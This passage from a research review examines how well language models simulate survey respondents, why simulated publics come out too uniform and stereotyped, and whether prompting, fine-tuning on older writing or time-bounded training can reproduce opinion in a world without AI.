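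Part of this success came from errors that cancelled out in the overall figure, because the simulated Democrats were too favourable to Trump and the simulated Republicans too critical. Both parties came out too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Simulating more people doesn't fix this. When Verasight increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but the model makes the same mistakes about Democrats however many it simulates.

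Pew's twins had the opposite fault and made the parties too uniform. This may be partly because each twin had to choose one answer, whereas Verasight collected probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 Republicans an 80% chance of approving of something, averaging those probabilities yields 80% approval, but choosing the likelier answer for each person yields 100%.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a representative Chilean survey and found accuracy above 90% for individuals on questions about trust. This shows that simulation can work outside the United States and on a subject other than elections. The accuracy is less impressive if Chileans mostly agreed. If nearly all of them distrust an institution, a model can be accurate by predicting distrust for everyone.

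### Which questions and groups come out well

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, compared 45 models on 20 collections of surveys and experiments from around the world. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's, and U gives every option the same share. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that is no better than U scores 0. On Pew's abortion question, Opus would score 100 × (1 − 21 / 15.5), or about −35. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole collection, so that a single question with nearly even answers can't produce an extreme score.

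The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and scores tended to rise with a model's size and general knowledge, so current models would probably do better. It is hard to tell how much better, because Pew's 12-point error came from a model a year newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Verasight found that newer models did not reliably help.

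Opinion questions gave some of the best results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, but only 20 on a survey of Latin America and about 5 on choices between gambles. Hu and colleagues found that when models predicted how people rate jokes or how manipulative they admit to being, the predictions were often worse than assuming every answer is equally common. Models seem to simulate people's stated values better than their choices, and unflattering traits worst of the three.

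The political opinions that are easiest to simulate are those that follow party lines. Verasight notes that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in approval of Trump, so a model given all three has little left to predict. In Taiwan, the language models in Ku and colleagues' test averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare but 23% on independence or unification. Part of that difference arises because the independence question had eleven answer options. But the random forest reached 56% with the same options, so the answers were more predictable than the language models' results suggest.

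Simulated respondents can differ from real ones even on a familiar, partisan question. Pew's twins overstated approval of Trump by 9 points in January and 12 in April. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and Pew found the same average error on these as on the whole set. Published results may help a model with a question that pollsters ask every week, but a few earlier polls don't seem to be enough to reduce its error.

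Models do badly on questions about recent events and on what people know. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, 94% of simulated Democrats thought it would leave the Iranian people worse off, compared with 56% of real ones. On 13 factual questions, such as which country Greenland belongs to, Pew Research Center found that real adults were right about half the time and their simulated twins about 80%. On opinion questions, the twins chose "not sure" 4% of the time, compared with 16% for people, even though the twins had been told that it was realistic not to know things. A simulated public is therefore better informed than the real one and more likely to have an opinion. Its answers also vary less. On 47% of the questions, Pew found at least one option that no twin chose.

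Hu and colleagues found that scores fell by almost 10 points when models had to simulate people with a given level of religious practice instead of the general population. Scores fell by about 5 points for groups defined by political views, and by little more than 1 point for men or women. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ strongly, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. But religion and politics are closely tied to people's values, so a developer who wants to represent the public's values needs to simulate religious people accurately.

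The questions that matter most for Y0 are those on which AI could have changed people's minds, such as whether getting help with an essay is cheating or whether to trust a doctor over a machine. Answers to these questions don't follow party lines. In its third experiment, Verasight simulated 2,000 people's answers to 52 questions, mostly on nonpolitical subjects such as health care, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points.

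## Why do simulated publics come out too uniform?

In Pew Research Center's simulated surveys, 98% of the "digital twins", or simulated Americans, said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. Another 24% of real adults said both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% said the United States benefits more, but hardly any twins gave these answers. On another question, the twins avoided the extremes. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, only 8% of them chose "very well" or "not at all well", the two ends of the scale, compared with 56% of real adults. The twins' answers also varied too little on nonpolitical subjects. None reported sleeping four hours or less a night, or ten hours or more, though 7% of real adults did.

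The twins' mistake about trade might not matter for the no-AI world if the model had only missed some recent news. But if the mistake came from how the model turns a profile into an answer, it will affect any public the model simulates. Simulating both worlds with the same model and subtracting one share from the other removes an error that adds 5 points to both, but it won't necessarily remove other errors. Suppose the model gives everyone the most common answer. If 60% of people agree today and 52% would have agreed without AI, the simulation puts both shares at 100% and shows no effect, when the true effect is 8 points. If the true shares are 52% and 48%, it puts them at 100% and 0% and shows an effect of 100 points instead of 4.

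### Playing a person and describing a public

Silicon sampling treats each simulated answer as a random draw from the answers that people with a certain profile would give. If 70% of those people would agree with a statement, 100 draws should produce about 70 agreements. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can draw randomly like this, starting with tasks that didn't involve simulating people. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of trials.

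Raising the temperature can't fix this uniformity. At temperature T, the odds between the two most likely options are e^(g/T), where g is the gap between the scores the model gives them. On some tasks g was about 14. Producing 70:30 odds from that gap would require a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues then put each of 100 Pew survey questions to 100 simulated people, whom they described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distribution of simulated answers differed from the real one by an average of 46 points in total variation distance. Copying the profiles from people who had answered the same question in Pew's survey didn't help (48 points). In a smaller test, they asked each simulated person each question 50 times, and for 57% of the person-question pairs the answer was the same every time.

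Next they dropped the simulated people and asked the model, once per question, what percentage of the public would choose each option. The error fell to 22 points. So the model has information about the spread of opinion that is lost when it plays one person at a time.

A plausible reason is that the model gives its best guess at the typical answer for a profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, while real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with that average. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with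 those of the specific person being simulated. Most people differ from the average for their profile in ways the profile doesn't reveal, and the models mostly left those differences out.

### What post-training does to the range of answers

To find out where the narrowing comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants developers made from them, on five tasks like the 70:30 one. Post-training raised the average error from 19 to 34 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 20 to 45 for Mistral-7B, and from 20 to 54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also measured the error after each stage of post-training for OLMo-2, whose developer has released the intermediate versions. The error was 24 points for the base model, 32 after training on example answers, 41 after training on preferences between answers, and 44 after a last stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

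Further training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens without instructions did slightly better than the original base model. Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of post-training. They ran the model with the parameters θ + ατ, where θ is the base model's parameters and τ is the change that post-training made to them. For the first stage of OLMo-2's post-training, the error rose from 24 points at α = 0 to 32 at α = 1 and 41 at α = 1.25, where the change is a quarter larger than the developer's.

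This is good evidence that post-training narrows the range, at least in models of this size, which are small by current standards. Suchecki and Florès note that earlier findings make post-training a plausible but unproven cause of the narrowing in the commercial models they tested.

The same pattern appears with real opinion questions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, took 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey and three base models with their post-trained versions. In "emulation", the model gave free-text interview answers as a member of the public or of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's categories. In "estimation", the model stated the percentages directly. These are the average errors in points of total variation distance:

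| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo-3, 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Base models were clearly better at answering as individual people, while post-trained models were mostly better at stating what percentage of people would choose each option. The base models' success was modest compared with giving every option the same share, which produces an error of 27.1 points. They did better on a measure that also counts how far along the scale a wrong answer lies, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, stated the percentages with an error of 14.2 points.

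Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who in turn plays, say, a Republican, so every answer passes through the same character. They add that post-training may simply make the most likely words even more likely, and they can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

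Either way, a company's training has influenced which opinions remain in the simulation. This complicates an estimate of Y0 because, even if the simulated people have never heard of a chatbot, the model playing them was trained to answer as its developer thinks a chatbot should.

### Opinions that hang together too well

Simulated people give too few different answers, and their opinions on one subject also predict their opinions on others too well. Political scientists call this predictability "constraint". *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One measure was the share of all variation explained by the first principal component, the single weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. In political surveys, this component often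 resembles a left-right scale. Its share was substantially higher for the models than for people, and the models lacked much of the weaker structure that remains in human opinion once the main dimension is set aside. Demographic traits also accounted for far more of the links between opinions among simulated people than among real ones.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured this in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three models and three American surveys. Simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The newest and largest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure. It had to answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have encouraged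 consistency, but the result gives no reason to expect better models to solve the problem.

Suchecki and Florès count how many independent dimensions the answers have. The count is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each principal component. For 15 questions it is 15 if the answers are unrelated and vary equally, and 1 if they all move together. Real Europeans scored 9.7, and the simulated ones scored 5.0 and 5.3. The data also show why the overall spread of answers is a poor check. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in real answers and 70% of the variation in Gemini's. The published figures imply that Gemini's answers varied nearly 90% as much as real people's overall, but only about a third as much among people with the same profile.

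*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a draft paper, attributes much of this uniformity to models relying heavily on a person's party and much less on the other facts in the profile. It covers about 30 models and 30 policy questions from a large 2021 survey. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 9 points for the whole public but 29 for Republicans. For Black Republicans, whose party and race suggest opposite stereotypes, it picked the side most of them favoured on only half of the questions, no better than chance. That figure is rough because the survey included only 121 Black Republicans.

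The model's reliance on party would distort an estimate of Y0. A simulated person who is a Republican in both worlds will give much the same answers in both, because little besides party affects the model's answers. If AI changed what Republicans think about privacy without changing anyone's party, the simulation would probably miss the change. If AI did move some people from one party to the other, the simulation would change their views on everything at once.

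Some of the stereotyping comes from the text that models learn from. Much of the text that mentions retired miners, for example, is by other people, and miners themselves seldom mention their background when they write. A model playing a retired miner may therefore draw on what others say about miners, whereas silicon sampling assumes that it has learned what miners tend to write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this by having GPT-4 play members of various groups and comparing its answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the imitations. They suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do, such as people with impaired vision. *A Tale of Two Identities*,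 an audit of 1,512 characters written by three models, also found too much emphasis on race and too much culturally coded language.

Outsiders wrote about other groups long before ChatGPT, so base models and time-bounded models learn from their descriptions too.

### Errors that belong to no group

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues offer a rival account in *Machine Bias* (2025). In their experiment with survey questionnaires, a model's answers to each question varied little and were strongly biased, but the bias favoured a different part of society from one question to the next, with no pattern. They call this machine bias. They disagree both with defenders of simulated respondents, who say that models can represent the public, and with critics, who say that models favour the views of certain social groups.

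Some of Pew's simulated results were much more uniform than real opinion. In the simulation, 88% said India's influence in the world had been growing (the real share was 30%), 77% said Canada's was shrinking (23%), and 92% said Iran's had stayed the same (33%). It is hard to name a group of Americans who hold these views. The order of the facts in a prompt can also change the results. When Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same profiles with the facts in 100 different orders, support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

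Researchers can mistake a model's arbitrary answering habits for sympathy with a social group. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as whichever option had the letter A, and when the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random. Random answers will look most like those of whichever group happens to be evenly divided between the options.

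Machine bias can't be the full explanation, because random errors wouldn't leave Republicans worse off in every model that Shor and colleagues tested. The two accounts may apply to different questions. Suchecki and Florès found that the models relied on whichever fact in the profile was closest in meaning to the question. When they removed the most influential fact, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. A profile usually contains a fact relevant to immigration, and the model uses it to produce a stereotype. But the profile may contain nothing useful on whether Canada is getting weaker, in which case the model gives a default answer that nobody chose.

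Arbitrary errors are harder to correct when estimating Y0. If a model always makes Republicans too conservative, a researcher can measure that error on today's public and subtract it. This doesn't work when the error changes direction from question to question, because measuring it on one question doesn't help predict it on the next, and pollsters have rarely asked most of the questions about AI's influence.

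### Partial repairs

Researchers try to correct this uniformity by adding variety. Jang and colleagues varied the question wording and the order of the options between simulated people, which cut the error from 46 to 36 points and brought the gaps between the parties closer to the real ones. Other researchers raise the model's temperature, tell it that real people hold mixed views, or write longer life stories. Bang and colleagues point out that these remedies have a drawback that shows up only when a survey is repeated. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later, but with these remedies, one model's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent. As a result, the simulated public seemed to change its mind about twice as much as the real public did. Anyone tracking opinion from 2022 to the present would mistake this noise for change.

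Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a ranking of values, and a few subjects on which they disagree with their party. Those who follow politics less disagree on more subjects. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one came closest to the real links between opinions in all six tests. But it also adjusts the answers to match published results for the whole public and for each party, and nobody has published such results for a world without AI.

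Asking a model for percentages avoids the problem of having it play individuals, and is probably the better choice for a single figure such as Y0. But it gives a researcher no simulated people to put in contact with one another, and no way to see which of them changed their minds. Base models keep more of the variety and carry less of a developer's training, but they shrink the differences between groups, and the companies with the strongest models don't release base versions of them.

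Old survey answers can restore some of the missing structure. *Matching-LLM* (2024) examined 30 pairs of questions on values, trust and ethics. For the United States, the language model alone produced answers so uniform that 11 of the 30 correlations couldn't be calculated, because a correlation requires the answers to both questions to vary. Adding people's past answers made all 30 calculable, and 23 fully agreed with the human pattern. But in this test, the past answers alone did just as well.

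## Can a model be made to answer as if AI had never arrived?

A simulated public could have a realistic variety of opinions and still not represent what people would think in a world without AI, because current models learned from text by and about people who already had ChatGPT. To address this, researchers can tell the model in the prompt to answer as if nobody had released a chatbot, fine-tune it on older writing, or train a new model from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

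### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Prompting is by far the easiest method, and forecasting researchers already use it. They want to test how well models predict events by using events that have already happened, but a recent model's training data often includes the outcomes. So they tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a model behave like one that was never trained on the outcomes.

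Researchers asked nine models for the probability of "yes" on about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to some questions became known before every model's knowledge cutoff, so they were probably in the training data. The answers to the rest became known after all the cutoffs. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

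The measure was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers they could have read than on the others. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If they are right, the arrival of ChatGPT should be among the hardest to suppress, since few recent events have had more coverage.

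Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so harder later questions probably don't explain the remaining gap. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stop in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have read about, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions most likely came from leakage.

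A researcher would not have detected the leakage by reading the models' explanations. When Li and colleagues had the models reason step by step, more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention anything after the cutoff, but the advantage remained. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later information least often, yet leaked more of it than the others. A simulated respondent who never mentions ChatGPT may therefore still give answers that depend on knowing about it.

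The wording of the instruction affects how much later knowledge leaks into a model's answers. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although the two set the same limit. Both instructions worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the phrasing and don't check each fact against the date. They then trained two small models to criticise answers that contained later facts, and this reduced leakage by about 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other.

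That is a large improvement, but it depends on being able to date what the answer contains. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, so a description of Twitter in 2015 shouldn't mention him. Most opinions can't be dated this way. Suppose a simulated teacher agrees that a good essay proves little about the pupil who handed it in. Some teachers thought so in 2021 because of helpful parents and essay-writing services, and many more may think so now because of chatbots. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the model is simulating a teacher from 2021 or one from today.

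### What else changes when AI is missing

A prompt can also change more of the model's assumptions than intended. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When today's price was higher, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the food expired.

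In ordinary life these are reasonable guesses. A high price on one item often means the shop is expensive or prices have gone up everywhere. But Gui and Toubia wanted to know what happens when a shop raises one price and everything else stays the same, and in the simulation other things changed too. The results were implausible. Among about 1,000 real Americans, fewer people wanted to buy a product as its price rose, but the simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at middling prices and less willing when the product was cheap.

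Reading that a price is high is different from making it high, and the same goes for the absence of AI. Let A = 0 mean that AI is absent, and let C stand for all the circumstances that the prompt leaves open, such as the state of the economy. The share of simulated people who agree with a statement is then

Σ P(agree | A = 0, C) P(C | A = 0),

where the sum runs over the possible circumstances. P(C | A = 0) is how likely those circumstances are, given the news that AI is absent. To estimate Y0, a researcher needs P(C | do(A = 0)) instead, which is how likely they are if somebody keeps AI from being released and interferes with nothing else. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

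For example, take the statement that governments should control technology companies more strictly. The prompt says that no company has ever released a chatbot. In the text that a recent model learned from, chatbots are everywhere, so their absence calls for an explanation. Governments might have banned them after a scandal, or a slump might have left no money to build them. Suppose that 70% of people would agree with the statement after a scandal and a ban, 40% in a slump and 50% if neither had happened. If the model's answers reflect a 40% chance of a ban, a 20% chance of a slump and a 40% chance of neither, the simulated share is

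0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%.

The no-AI world as defined here has neither a ban nor a slump, so the right answer is 50%. If 58% agree today, AI's true effect is 8 points, but the simulated estimate would be 2 points.

Some of the other changes are correct. Without generative AI, some people would have different jobs, schools would set different homework, and shares in chip makers would probably be worth less. These differences result from AI's absence, so Y0 should include their effects on opinion. The simulation should change what AI caused and leave alone whatever could have caused AI's absence. A model that has learned only which things tend to occur together can't reliably tell the two apart.

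An obvious fix is to describe the circumstances in the prompt, stating that there was no ban and no slump and giving details of the government, wages and prices. Gui and Toubia tried this with their simulated shoppers. Adding details such as age and income improved the results, but they were still not realistic. Adding the prices of competing products created a new problem. The model gave those prices more weight than real shoppers do, since real shoppers often don't look at them.

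This side effect complicates simulating a world without AI. Someone in that world who was asked whether getting help with an essay is cheating would think of parents, friends and paid ghostwriters, not chatbots. A prompt that mentions chatbots to rule them out makes them central to the question, and each further sentence explaining their absence adds to the emphasis.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment itself, including the fact that only one price varies. This improved the results for every model they tested. In a prompt for Y0, a researcher could likewise describe both worlds, state that they were identical until late 2022, and ask how the same person would answer in each. That should produce fewer answers based on an imaginary ban on AI. But the model would then have to ignore the description of AI when answering for the no-AI world. Models are poor at ignoring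 what they have been told or have learned, so the more explicit prompt could increase AI's influence on those answers.

AI's influence on opinion is an effect, and researchers have less evidence on how well simulations estimate effects than on how well they estimate averages. Gui and Toubia cite earlier work by Toubia and others that simulated 11 behavioural economics experiments. The simulations predicted individual answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the effects.

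### Retraining a modern model on older writing

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it might work where an instruction fails. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compared the two methods by having models write in the style of books from 1905 to 1914.

They first tested style. They gave GPT-4o a passage from a book of the period, along with its date, and asked it to continue the text. A separate model then estimated when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it 20 examples of period prose didn't help. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on about 2,000 passages. The estimated dates of its continuations were almost the same as those of the real books.

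Old-fashioned prose can still contain modern ideas, so Underwood and colleagues also asked experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beriberi, a disease that doctors at the time often blamed on a fungus but that is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Another, from 1913, described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a place without air. The researchers turned the passages into questions and had the models answer them.

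At first the experts judged single answers and said whether someone could have written them in 1914. They found this very hard and agreed with one another only moderately. One difficulty was deciding how prejudiced an answer had to be to sound right for 1914. In a second test, a new group of experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the real one:

| Source of the answer | How often experts picked it as the real one |
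|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 4% |

Experts picked the real answers more often than the fine-tuned model's, so they could still tell a difference. But they were wrong 44% of the time, and in most of those cases they chose the fine-tuned model's answer. That is a good result for a method that cost $29.50. The prompted models' answers were sometimes recognisable because they said that something was "not yet known" in 1914. Such disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of the answers, depending on the model.

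Fine-tuning would probably help less with the no-AI world. Much of what the model had to learn in this experiment was vocabulary and tone, which are easy to pick up from a few hundred examples. People wrote in 2022 much as they do in 2026, so the important differences are in attitudes, not style. Fine-tuning also leaves most of the earlier training in place. Underwood and colleagues mention work in historical linguistics that found fine-tuned models still showed knowledge from later periods, and they tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

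### Training only on text from before a certain date

Underwood and colleagues used a small model of this kind for comparison, GPT-1914, trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It matched the style of the period almost as well as the fine-tuned model did, though its writing made less sense than GPT-4o's. They describe training from scratch as the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism".

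Two larger models have since shown that the guarantee is only as reliable as the dates on the training text. They are Talkie, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), and TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Last year of training text | Parameters | Amount of text | Later events that leaked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
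| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.8 billion | 26.5 billion tokens | None reported |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | The founding of Czechoslovakia (1918), the US Civil Rights Act (1964) |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations, the division of Germany |

Leaks can occur when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Luo and colleagues traced the leak about the Civil Rights Act to the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913. Both teams had filtered their text for later material, but some still got through.

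To measure how much had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked several time-bounded models about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted if it gave the right year and some correct detail. TypewriterLM did this for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff and Talkie for practically none. But TypewriterLM also recalled only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie 34.5%. A model that recalls so little from before its cutoff could have been trained on a good deal of later text without this test revealing it. Luo and colleagues also warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in. That leak matters most for opinion research, but their test couldn't detect it.

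Time-bounded models are also much less capable than current commercial ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 866 questions from 187 texts dated 1831 to 1930. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian, writing in 1922, would have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian's actual answer was that Indians had founded their own college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject.

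The researchers scored the models in two ways. For models that anyone can download, they could look up the probability that the model gave to the real answer and to several wrong ones. Talkie did best on this test. On fill-in-the-gap questions, it gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. A model with the same design but trained on the modern web did so 18.2% of the time, because it often gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic wording.

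In the other test, the models wrote their own answers, and another model compared these with real passages. On the hardest tasks, such as writing a passage that might have appeared in a given magazine, real text scored 90 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4, and the conversational version of Talkie 32.9. The description of the writer clearly guided the commercial models. GPT-5.4's score on these tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it descriptions that belonged to other questions.

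This is the best evidence for prompting. Models trained on text from after 1930 wrote more convincing period answers than a model trained on almost none of it. Their scores have also risen quickly since GPT-4o, which scored 26. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may be models that reason about how the past differs from the present, rather than models with no knowledge of the present. They point out that human historians also work this way.

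But the commercial models tended to exaggerate whatever makes the past seem strange. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue said "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't have, and the women were too pious. A simulated public without AI could become a similar caricature, with everyone naive about technology. Modern models can also draw on a century of historical writing about how the Victorians differed from us, but nobody has written such a history of a world without AI.

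Producing one suitable answer is also a different skill from giving the right probability to every answer, and a survey result depends on those probabilities. The time-bounded model did better at assigning probabilities, but Underwood and colleagues don't think any model is good enough yet to be a firm basis for research.

### Moving the cutoff to late 2022

The training text for a time-bounded model of the no-AI world would end in late 2022, rather than in 1913 or 1930. This removes the biggest practical difficulty, the shortage of text, because by 2022 people were publishing enormous amounts of it in digital form. Books from before 1931, by contrast, exist on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from copies that people typed out.

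Some suitable models may already exist. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models built to test financial forecasts, with a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's. GPT-3's training data contains nothing about ChatGPT, but it ends more than two years too early.

Dating the text remains hard. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that website owners often update a page without changing its publication date, and that an old article may have newer comments or links beside it. They searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date, and another was about the Electoral College, which has little to do with 6 January unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A researcher who collected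 old text with this kind of search would get a selection that reflects later events, even if every page were correctly dated.

A company's stated cutoff for its model is not reliable either. Paleka and colleagues describe it as a guideline, partly because it may cover only the main training text and not the human ratings that the company collected afterwards. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told this model that its cutoff was November, it described a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though it could have guessed the date from earlier news. The researchers recommend a margin of a few months. For the no-AI world, this would mean using models with a stated cutoff in the summer of 2022 or earlier.

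*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows what can happen when a collection of texts has no dates. Liu wanted a Classical Chinese model trained on nothing written after 1840. In the first attempt, a program assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. It wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When asked to continue a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, the finished model added the next reign.

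Liu then used a language model to re-date more than 9,600 books, removed suspicious paragraphs and trained a new model. This removed the obvious signs of later text, but a search for other signs found prefaces from 1914 and 1921, at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and thousands of notes by a modern editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed these. Finding no later knowledge when questioning a model is therefore only weak evidence that its training text contained none.

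Liu also measured how improbable the events of each year in two later histories were under the new model, relative to a modern model. This relative improbability had begun to rise by the 1820s and climbed steadily for decades, whereas a sharp cutoff would have made it jump at 1840. The cutoff was not sharp because officials compiled the court records for 1821 to 1850 only in 1856, so the model's training text contained little about the last 20 years before 1840.

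The same thing would happen on a smaller scale with a cutoff in late 2022. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, in reviews, research papers, memoirs and arguments. Training data that ends in November 2022 will therefore contain far more about 2019 than about the autumn of 2022, yet that autumn is the starting point for any estimate of how opinion would have developed without AI.

Even a perfect collection of text from before the cutoff would record what people wrote, which is not the same as what the public thought. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, and that it would be very difficult to test whether a model represents a random sample of people from the streets of 1850. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to Talkie changed people's picture of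 the past. Participants became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. But Yakura and colleagues state that such a conversation doesn't establish what the people of 1930 believed.

A model with a 2022 cutoff has a great advantage over one with a 1930 cutoff, because by 2022 pollsters had been interviewing representative samples for decades. Survey files record interview dates, so a developer could fine-tune a time-bounded model on these surveys, much as Imam did with published results, without including anything from after the cutoff. This would correct some of the bias in written text.

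The last problem is that training a time-bounded model to answer questions can give it modern habits. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on question-and-answer pairs that they made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Talkie still followed instructions poorly, so they trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this inevitably gives Talkie some modern behaviour. After similar training, an earlier version began to answer in bulleted lists.

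Lists are harmless, but a judge from 2026 may also prefer answers that are polite, balanced or cautious by 2026 standards. That preference could bring AI's influence into a model that has never read about AI. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by restricting each of TypewriterLM's example answers to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They still used Claude to write some of the questions.

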